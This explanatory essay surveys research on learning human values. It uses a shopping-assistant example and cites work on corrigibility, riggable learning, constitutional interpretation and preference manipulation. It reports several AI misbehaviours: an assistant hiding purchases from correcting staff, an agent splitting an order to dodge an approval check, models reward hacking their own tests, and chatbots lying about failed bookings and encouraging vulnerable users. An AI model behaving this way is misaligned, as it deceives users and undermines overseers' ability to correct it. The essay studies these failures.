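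The idea was first tested in a small simulated world, where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person had stayed on the path has no reason to push them, so it takes the long path. But this scoring doesn't make the agent careful to avoid accidents. If each of its moves has a 10% chance of being random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short path.

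Farquhar and colleagues' second simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate made them drift less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if they would be safe from an agent that influences them without trying to. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say that it seems hard to prove.

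In a real system, the designer would have to find out how Nora would shop if she had received the vouchers but her tastes had developed as though she hadn't. Nobody can observe that combination, so estimating it over several steps requires a simulation or further assumptions. The designer must also measure psychological states and decide which of them count as delicate, and that decision is partly ethical.

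*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes directly limiting how much a system changes someone's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and limits both the total shift and the shift in any single step. This would restrict accidental influence as well, but it requires a baseline and a way to measure preferences.

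### Protection from the agent, but not from the designer

These designs stop the agent from choosing a convenient goal, but someone could already have built one into the learning process. A process that always concludes that Nora values snacking is uninfluenceable, like any process that never learns. It earns the assistant 10 points every time, more than any design in the table, so a company that compared learning processes by the assistant's score would pick it.

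The default policy gives the designer a less obvious way to do the same thing. If the default is the evening wording instead of the morning one, the counterfactual assistant will conclude that Nora values snacking 90% of the time instead of 30%. The assistant can't influence the result in either case, but the designer has made the choice that the assistant would otherwise have made.

If the default were silence, which may look more neutral, a counterfactual assistant would stay at 50:50 and buy crisps, however clearly Nora told it what she wanted. This is because the original process would have stayed at 50:50 if the assistant had never asked her anything.

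Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. So even after confirming that a process is uninfluenceable, an assessor should ask why its designers chose the default they did, or the link they did between values and behaviour.

### Correcting a system while it runs

The designers may have made a mistake, so people will want to be able to correct the system after switching it on. A corrigible system must let them, but this almost certainly makes the learning process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues say that to avoid this, the designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

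Suppose staff at the shopping company can switch Nora's assistant from A to B after reading its order summaries. They will do so 40% of the time if the summaries list the crisps plainly, and 20% of the time if the assistant files them under "groceries". Under the original scoring, honest summaries are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 points and vague ones 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Because the staff can correct the assistant, it has an incentive to hide what it buys.

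Counterfactual learning removes this reason, but it may also make the correction useless. If the default is that the assistant never places an order, the staff would have had no summaries to read and no reason to switch it, so the assistant can ignore them when they do. People often most need an agent to accept the corrections they make because of something it has done.

A direct learner would treat the switch as evidence about what Nora values. This works if the designer has modelled the staff well. If the designer has modelled them as usually pressing the wrong button, the assistant will ignore a justified correction and, given that model, be right to do so.

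Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function and ignores that people may change it. In the world of rocks and diamonds, this agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it collects diamonds after the user corrects it. An agent that foresaw the correction would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. The result holds only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world and depends only on outcomes there.

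Such an agent still has a riggable learning process, since its behaviour affects what people decide, but it doesn't count a favourable change to its goal as a gain. The drawback is that it doesn't plan for corrections, even predictable ones, so it may spend a morning moving rocks into the goal area and an afternoon moving them out again. It also has no reason to protect the means of correcting it. If the assistant could save money by cancelling the service that sends its summaries to the staff, it might do so without any wish to avoid correction. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, and indifference doesn't achieve that.

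Designers can combine the two approaches by building an agent that learns through an uninfluenceable process and plans for what it may learn, but ignores the possibility that people will replace the process. If the process causes trouble, people can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function. This seems the most promising compromise, although the agent still wouldn't protect people's ability to make the replacement.

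Whether to fix the learning process in advance or keep it open to correction depends on which mistakes the designer expects. Fixing it protects people from being steered but risks locking in a bad default or a bad model of human behaviour. Keeping it open lets people repair those mistakes, but they then have to watch for an agent that influences their decisions. Designers still know little about how to specify what people value, so keeping the process open seems the better choice for now.

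### What has been tried in language models

As of October 2026, no published work seems to implement counterfactual learning, direct learning, algebraic correction or path-specific objectives in a language model. The word "counterfactual" appears in recent work on reward models with a different meaning. *DynaCF* (2026) edits superficial features of an answer while keeping its main content, to make a reward model less reliant on those features. It doesn't involve asking what people would have said under a default policy.

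The closest experiments are in *MONA*, which compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model much weaker than today's, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model could therefore influence the standard for its own work, much as Nora's assistant can by choosing its question. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set. With the other method, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

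The method doesn't help when a single step is enough, as when a chatbot gets a high rating for telling a user what they want to hear. It also wouldn't help if a leading question won Nora's immediate approval.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, by describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The alternative method prevented this when another language model rated the rewritten text directly.

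The problem came back when the researchers based the approval on results instead. They passed the rewritten text to a second model that was no longer learning, and rewarded the first model according to the second model's loan decision. The first model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the second model responded to it. Although the second model couldn't change, its decision still depended on the first model's action, and Farquhar and colleagues say a designer must avoid that dependence.

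## Choosing the assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Even if Nora's assistant can't steer its learning process, it still needs a normative assumption to choose between attribution A, under which she values snacking, and attribution B, under which she values her health but lapses when she snacks. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that facts about what is don't establish what ought to be.

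Some normative assumptions exclude attributions. "Nobody plans to ruin her own health" rules out the version of Nora with reversed signs. Other assumptions turn behaviour into evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with odds of three to one that Nora values snacking over her health. The designer assumes that what people say about themselves in the morning matches their values nine times out of ten. Her regretful morning remark is then nine times as probable if she values her health, so the odds that she values snacking fall to one to three.

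### Assuming that people choose well, apart from random slips

The usual assumption is that choices are noisily optimal, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under this assumption, the more consistently someone makes a mistake, the stronger the preference inferred from it. Suppose Nora snacks on 29 evenings out of 30, and that doing so is a mistake. The best fit values a snack at ln 29, or about 3.4 points, more than going without. If she snacked on all 30 evenings, the best-fitting gap would be infinite.

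*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that allows only random slips can't distinguish these explanations. Assuming a specific bias helps only if it is the right one. A system that assumed she overvalued immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

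Knowing which bias a person has can be very useful for inferring her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can infer what she wants.

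*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption behind the whole approach, that human behaviour is well described as approximately maximising a reward function. If the paper is right, a better list of biases won't be enough, because Nora may not be pursuing a single score for snacks and health, even imperfectly.

### Trusting reflection, or other people's judgement

A designer could instead assume that what people say on reflection outranks what they do on impulse. This favours attribution B, and Nora's friends might well agree. But reflection can mislead. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides after much thought that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Most readers think his impulse is the better guide to what he cares about.

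The designer must also specify what counts as reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. If the assistant may choose when Nora reflects and what it asks her first, it has much the same opportunity to influence her answers as it had with the evening wording.

The designer could also rely on the standards people share for judging one another's mistakes. The shopping company could ask a hundred people whether Nora's snacking looks like a lapse. This would be cheap and would probably rule out the absurd attributions. However, the answers are also behaviour, so the designer must assume that the panel answers honestly and knows enough about Nora. Panels can share a prejudice, such as the belief that people with little money are careless when they buy treats. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have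 blind spots about their own biases, which is a reason for caution if most of the panel also snack in the evening.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known goals

Researchers can avoid naming a bias by first watching people in tasks where the goal is known. For example, the company could observe Nora buying everything on a neighbour's shopping list, work out what mistakes she tends to make, and use that pattern to interpret what she buys for herself.

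Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people whose goals they had set. Each person moved around a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, and another looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident person underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Two more gave extra weight to immediate rewards, but only one of them foresaw that it would be tempted. The researchers added a noisy version of each, making twelve in all.

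The researchers used a neural network as the planner. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicts what the person will do. They trained it on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the reward functions that best explained another 1,000 examples. In a second method, with no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together to fit 8,000 examples. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and the second also assumes that people are close to optimal.

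The table shows how much of the available reward an agent would get by planning perfectly for the reward functions each method inferred. The method in the last column uses an exact calculation instead of a network and assumes the person acts nearly optimally.

| Simulated person | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisily optimal | Planner learned from known goals | Planner and goals learned together | Exact calculation |
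|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Tempted without foreseeing it, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network, which lowered performance by about 11 percentage points for the optimal person. Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact calculation beat both learning methods for all six people without noise, even the biased ones, because its assumption was roughly right for them. It did worst for some of the noisy people, where its assumption was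 wrong and it failed almost completely. Networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the approximation loss may well be smaller now.

Better networks wouldn't remove the need for normative assumptions. Somebody still has to specify what the person wanted in the known tasks and assume that her errors there resemble her errors elsewhere. The second assumption may be wrong, since Nora may follow a neighbour's list perfectly because nothing on it tempts her. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they tested no real people.

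### Building on partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong proposed starting from a person's thoughts instead of her behaviour. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes a division of labour in which the AI does most of the inference and people supply the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the results.

The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison that someone makes mentally between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Because this definition refers to mental states, the impossibility theorems about behaviour don't apply to it. Armstrong says that counting these comparisons as preferences is still a normative assumption, which we choose to make.

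One way the AI would find partial preferences is by asking short hypothetical questions, since long ones could lead the person towards an answer. It would weight each preference by its intensity and extend it to situations the person has never considered. People also have preferences about their preferences, and the AI would use these to adjust the weights before adding up the results.

Suppose Nora's liking for crisps gives a packet 3 points and her concern for her health takes away 2. The total is 1, so the assistant buys the packet. But she also wishes she cared less about crisps. If that wish halves the weight of her liking, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the assistant doesn't buy it. The decision changes once the weight falls by more than a third, but Nora has never thought about how much it should fall, so the designer has to supply the rule that turns her wish into a number.

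Partial preferences can also contradict one another. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who feels that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. By that ranking, each city is nicer than itself once you go all the way round, so the method needs another rule to break such cycles. After working through a whole example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong suspected there was a cleaner way to combine the preferences than the one he had proposed.

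Extending people's values to new situations may be harder still. Someone who values happy experiences may have no idea how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system is having one. Armstrong also expected people to resist the finished result simply because a machine had told them what they really want. He suggested that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. That would bring back the manipulation the method was supposed to avoid.

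### Would capable learners reach the same assumptions?

Designers would have less to decide if any sufficiently capable learner arrived at the same normative assumptions. This is somewhat plausible, because people's judgements of one another largely agree, so there is a common pattern to learn. Representing people's values may also be an efficient way to predict their behaviour. Representing what Nora is trying to achieve helps predict what she will buy, say and regret, just as knowing the right answers in a mathematics class helps predict the wrong ones. Even values that people profess but don't live up to are useful for prediction, because people use them to describe themselves.

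However, the common pattern has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Other work they cite found that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed within one culture, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A capable learner could accurately predict what each group would call a mistake, and what Nora would call one before and after an argument, but it would still have several standards to choose from.

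The grid experiments also give a reason to doubt that good prediction leads to the right values. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the reward functions together without first imitating an optimal agent, the model predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves in new grids, the most of any method they tried. But an agent that planned for the reward functions the model had inferred got only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the moves but got 98% of the reward. These are very small worlds, and individual moves are hard to predict because several are often equally good.

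Even if every capable learner found the same variable for what people regard as Nora's mistakes, they wouldn't necessarily treat those mistakes as mistakes. A sales system could predict exactly which purchases she will regret and use that prediction to make its offers at nine in the evening. Something in the system's design or training has to connect its prediction that people would call a purchase a lapse to the goal of not catering to lapses.

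It therefore matters which kind of convergence someone is claiming. Capable systems will probably represent ordinary human judgements in similar ways, at least in familiar situations. That could help, because researchers who learned to find such a representation inside a model might be able to define the model's goal in terms of it. But there seems to be no good reason to expect the systems to converge on using it as a standard.

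### Who chooses

Designers can fix the assumptions before the system runs, so the system gains nothing by favouring one over another. The designers may still pick the assumptions that suit them, as they may with a default policy, so it helps if someone outside the company can read the assumptions and the reasons for them.

The people affected could choose the assumptions instead. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 proposed principles for an AI system and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The organisers still had to filter and rewrite the proposals, because some contradicted each other and one required the AI to protect its existence at all costs. In another experiment, participants who chose rules without knowing how the rules would affect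 them gave more support to protecting the worst-off.

The system can't influence people's choice of these assumptions if they choose once, before it starts, but it can if they keep choosing while they use it, which makes the process riggable. For example, Nora could tell her assistant on the first day to follow her morning self whenever she contradicts herself. If the assistant can later ask whether she still means it, the timing of that question will matter as much as the timing of the original question did.

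The remaining option is to let the agent decide as it goes. He et al. report a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly virus outbreak. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety, then later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. Nobody had told it how to weigh protection against freedom, so it decided for itself.

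GPT-4 had nothing obvious to gain from either reading. Nora's assistant originally scored 10 points for serving A and 1 for serving B, so it could gain up to 9 points if it were allowed to decide whether her morning remarks count. Making its score depend on a reading it can't affect removes this incentive, but then someone else has chosen the reading.

A mixed approach seems best for now. The designers would decide how to resolve disagreements, the people affected would supply as much of the content of the assumptions as they can before the system runs, and the agent would report cases where an assumption changes what it does. Its scoring would have to avoid penalizing these reports, or the agent will tend to treat ambiguous cases as clear.

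### Rules for reading a written specification

Chatbot developers now write down many of their normative assumptions. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers, and developers use these judgements to train the chatbot. A written principle can still be read in different ways, so training still depends on a choice between interpretations, now of the principle rather than of human behaviour.

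He and colleagues measured how often models read the same principle differently. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in May 2023, and asked five openly available models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For each case they computed the entropy of the verdicts,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges that gave the verdict y. For a yes-or-no verdict, with logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the judges split evenly. Five judges who divide four to one score 0.72.

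For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the cases. For a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in over 85% of cases. A rule about clearly preferring human control was also among the five with the most disagreement. Some of this disagreement may arise because such rules are hard to apply to everyday conversations. A careful human panel would probably also split on whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

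They tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One was to tell every judge to read the rule using one of twelve strategies, such as keeping to the narrow wording or following the broad purpose. Judges given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules tested. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule. Many strategies improved agreement on the rule about unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few improved agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

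The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed revisions, and He and colleagues kept those that lowered disagreement between twelve interpreters, all the same model following different strategies. The table paraphrases five rules and gives their average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
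| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect people's privacy, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Don't infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
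| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions require less than the originals. A plain account of Roman slavery satisfies the new rule because it doesn't promote slavery, but it might fail a rule that requires every answer to oppose slavery. Some of the agreement may therefore come from weaker rules that almost any answer satisfies. He et al. acknowledge that consistent readings need not match what the rule's author intended.

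A precise rule can also go wrong when a judge follows it too closely. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against developers' published guidelines. OpenAI's guidelines told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to do so with disclaimers and generic advice. The models acting as judges therefore gave failing marks to answers that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues thought those answers respected the guideline's purpose and its wording was at fault.

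Developers now give their models some guidance on interpretation. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, placing its own rules above those of developers and users. It also asks the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking.

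Both approaches should prevent mistakes like the one about CPR. They also leave the model with more discretion than a literal rule would, because it has to infer what the author intended. Ranking whose instructions take priority doesn't settle what those instructions mean. If one reading benefits the model, the model may find that reading the most coherent.

Anthropic's constitution warns Claude against motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish a task, and asks it to be especially careful before deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply. This puts a heavier burden of proof on the convenient reading, which seems right, but the model has to notice which reading is convenient. Suppose Nora's assistant needs her approval for any purchase over £50, and it splits an £80 order in two. The safeguard works only if the assistant recognises that treating the order as two purchases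 lets it go ahead without asking her.

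## Checking whether the system changes the people it learns from

Under its original scores, Nora's assistant does better if she values snacking (attribution A) than if she values her health (B), so it gains if a year of vouchers and cheerful messages about treats makes A true. If the assistant had only asked her at a time that favored A, her values would have stayed the same, and someone who knew them could have pointed out the mistake. But once the vouchers and messages have changed her values, the assistant's reading is correct, so an assessor has to look at how Nora came to hold them.

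### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong pointed out that an AI told to satisfy human preferences, and able to change them, may turn people into fanatics for whichever goal it can serve most easily. He proposed that if people's final values depend heavily on the values the AI started with, this is a sign of such manipulation.

The shopping company could look for this sign by running the assistant on two similar groups of customers, using the original scores for the first group and multiplying every score under B by 20 for the second. The assistant then gains most by making the first group keen on snacks and the second keen on health. The new scores may change what the assistant puts in customers' baskets even if it can't influence what they value. But in that case the two groups should still want much the same things at the end, so a large difference in what they want would have to come from the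 assistant.

The sign doesn't work if the AI produces yes-men, as Armstrong recognised. A Nora who agrees to everything suits the assistant under either set of scores, so both runs would produce the same compliant customers and comparing them would not reveal the problem. An assessor would need another check, such as whether customers still turn down offers they would have turned down a year earlier.

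The sign can also appear when nobody is being manipulated. If one good teacher loves chemistry and another loves history, their pupils will probably end up with different interests, but few people would call either teacher manipulative.

### A model in which values can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the person's values part of what the system can affect. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. They then add a second changing quantity, θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including their beliefs and moods. The rule for what happens next covers both:

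T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Here, taking action a in state s with a person in condition θ leads to a new state s′ and a new condition θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can get a high reward before the person changes and a low reward afterward.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state of mind.

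| Action | Score by the original Bob | Score by Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose each action gets the score Bob would give it at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he hates them at the first step and loves them afterward. The best policy is therefore to convert him, although the original Bob would score those three steps at −300. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the best policy is to do nothing.

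Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. They prove a result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then moment-by-moment scoring over a long enough period always creates an incentive to make the change. This condition depends only on how well each version of the person can be satisfied, not on whether the earlier version would have agreed to the change.

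Making systems plan only a step or two ahead removes some incentives to influence people but creates others, because some influence raises reward immediately and lowers it by more later. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click and then erodes the reader's trust. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that looks further ahead may not.

One could also try to avoid the problem by treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that covers everything. That function would still have to score showing a conspiracy theory to a man who hates it now and will love it afterwards. Scoring it by his opinion at the time gives the moment-by-moment rule again, while using any other opinion is a different choice about whose values count.

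### Eight answers to whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which scores the system's actions by a different version of the person. The table's third column shows what the system does when Bob starts in his original state and the period lasts at least three steps.

| Notion | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
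| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system converts him | Unwanted influence, whenever later versions are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts him | Unwanted influence, since earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences, and can still change the person |
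| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | It leaves him alone | Can still change the person, and aims no higher than their natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their values develop | It leaves him alone | Often too cautious to do anything useful |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It leaves him alone | Permits clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
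| Privileged reward | One version that the designer declares correct | Depends on which Bob the designer picks | Needs a normative assumption, and can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no system | It leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system scored by a person's initial values can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by the young Derek's values encourages him to write, which turns him into someone who dislikes being a poet. It then keeps encouraging him, although he now scores each step at −10. The same thing can happen under the natural shifts and privileged reward objectives.

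Optimizing for people's initial reward functions can also lock them into the values they started with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his reward function, the best policy under that function is to keep him one. If he loses interest by chance, the system will try to win him back. Periodically retraining the system on his current values might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask it to continue.

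ParetoUD is the most careful of the eight. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by R_θ, π is the system's policy and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows a therapy chatbot to change someone if the person before and the person after would both score the result at least as high as having no chatbot. It can't help Bob, because his original self prefers doing nothing to any other policy.

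Developers who assume that values stay fixed still use one of these notions. A recommender that learns from clicks as they happen comes close to real-time reward. In RLHF, annotators usually judge an answer after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues liken to final reward. If flattery in the answer has won the annotator over by then, the score reflects its influence. Learning a reward model once and then training on it for a long time is closer to initial reward.

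Their examples are tiny, with numbers chosen to show that each notion can fail. They rule out a general guarantee for any of the eight notions, but a designer can't use them to estimate how often the failures would occur in a real product.

### When help and manipulation look the same

Diana has an AI personal trainer that can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and would want the trainer to continue them, even on days when she is tired and objects.

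Carroll and colleagues give this example the same mathematical structure as Bob's, with the same scores and the same effects of each action. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to the system that converts Bob. A formula based only on the states, actions and scores must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot match both judgments.

Underdetermination is worse when the system can change people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that behaviour doesn't reveal the reward function. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it, but the designer still can't tell from this information whether a change was help or manipulation.

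The model leaves out facts that seem to matter. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, and Diana may have hired the trainer precisely because she knew she would resist. A richer model could include both facts. Carroll and colleagues suggest, for instance, letting people score changes to their own values directly. But somebody has to decide that truth and prior consent make influence acceptable, and the people who score the changes may themselves have changed.

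The choice of baseline causes a similar problem, because the definition of an incentive for influence compares the system with one that does nothing, and it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For Nora, the alternative to the assistant might be an app that fills her basket with last week's order, or an afternoon in a supermarket full of advertisements for crisps. Suppose she would become a little keener on snacks with the assistant, much keener with the supermarket and no keener with the old order. The assistant then influences her towards snacks if the baseline is the old order, but protects her from that influence if the baseline is the supermarket.

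The difficulty is greatest when a preference is just forming. If the assistant shows Nora pictures of Lisbon and she starts saving for a trip there, it may have helped her find out what she wanted, or it may have persuaded her to want something new. Asking her won't show which happened, because she would be glad of the pictures either way.

### What it means to override a preference

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define illegitimate influence using the planner p and the reward function R. A person's full policy includes what they would do if someone drugged or pressured them. Suppose an attribution (p, R) fits all of this behaviour. An agent's action overrides the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret by R, meaning that they serve their values much worse than they could have.

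Applying the definition requires an attribution. Suppose the assistant sends Nora health warnings every evening for a month, and she stops snacking. Each evening with crisps is worth 1 point under A, and each evening without them is worth 1 point under B.

| What the assistant does | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends warnings for 30 evenings | 30 | 0 |
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 30 |

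The warnings overrode what she valued if A is right, but helped her if B is right. Taken literally, the definition also implies that under B the assistant overrides her reward function by leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this consequence, saying that the definition has no natural zero, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as an override. They add that it doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination, which are probably what most people would appeal to if the warnings bothered them.

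Their formal example shows why observing the person after the change can't replace the attribution. An agent can leave a person alone, or switch them to a policy that maximises some new reward function. Afterwards, three attributions fit everything the person does:

- They are rational in both situations, and value the new goal whenever the agent has intervened.
- The intervention destroyed their rationality, but by coincidence left them doing exactly what they value in that situation.
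- Their values never changed, and the agent is making them act against those values.

Only under the third has the agent overridden anything.

An agent may have a reason to change the person it learns from even if it has a fixed prior over what that person values. Suppose Nora would get 10 points by living according to her present values. The assistant is 99% sure that those are her values whatever happens. It assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that if it rewired her to love a new goal, that goal would be what she really valued. It can choose the goal, so it picks one that is very easy to satisfy and would score 300. The rewired Nora would still get 8 points by her present values. The expected score from rewiring her is then 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 × 8 = 10.92 points, compared with 10 for leaving her as she is.

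A designer could remove this gain by capping the best total under every reward function at 10. But a cap doesn't help if Nora makes mistakes. If she gets only 7 points on her own, an assistant that could take over her choices and make them perfectly would gain 3 points even if it knew exactly what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from people who aren't rational. Path-specific objectives, which give an agent no credit for benefits that come through changes in the person, would remove the first incentive. They would remove the second, to take over her choices, only if the designer also treated her control over those choices as something to protect.

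### Training language models on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn when their reward is a thumbs up from the user. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

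The conversations covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Help with bookings, where the booking tool fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie about it, or to cast doubt on the trip |
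| Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so they weren't limited to one small model.

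Realistically, only some users of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues split users into a vulnerable group, who approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and a larger group who didn't. The vulnerable users' background descriptions also made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

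The reward favors targeting because 2% of users approve of encouragement and the other 98% don't. To win approval from both groups, the chatbot has to tell them apart and encourage only the 2%.

The first of two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only modestly. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which could mislead a developer who relied on such tests. The tests were already weak evidence, because training on users' approval often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable the scores were no different from those of the original model.

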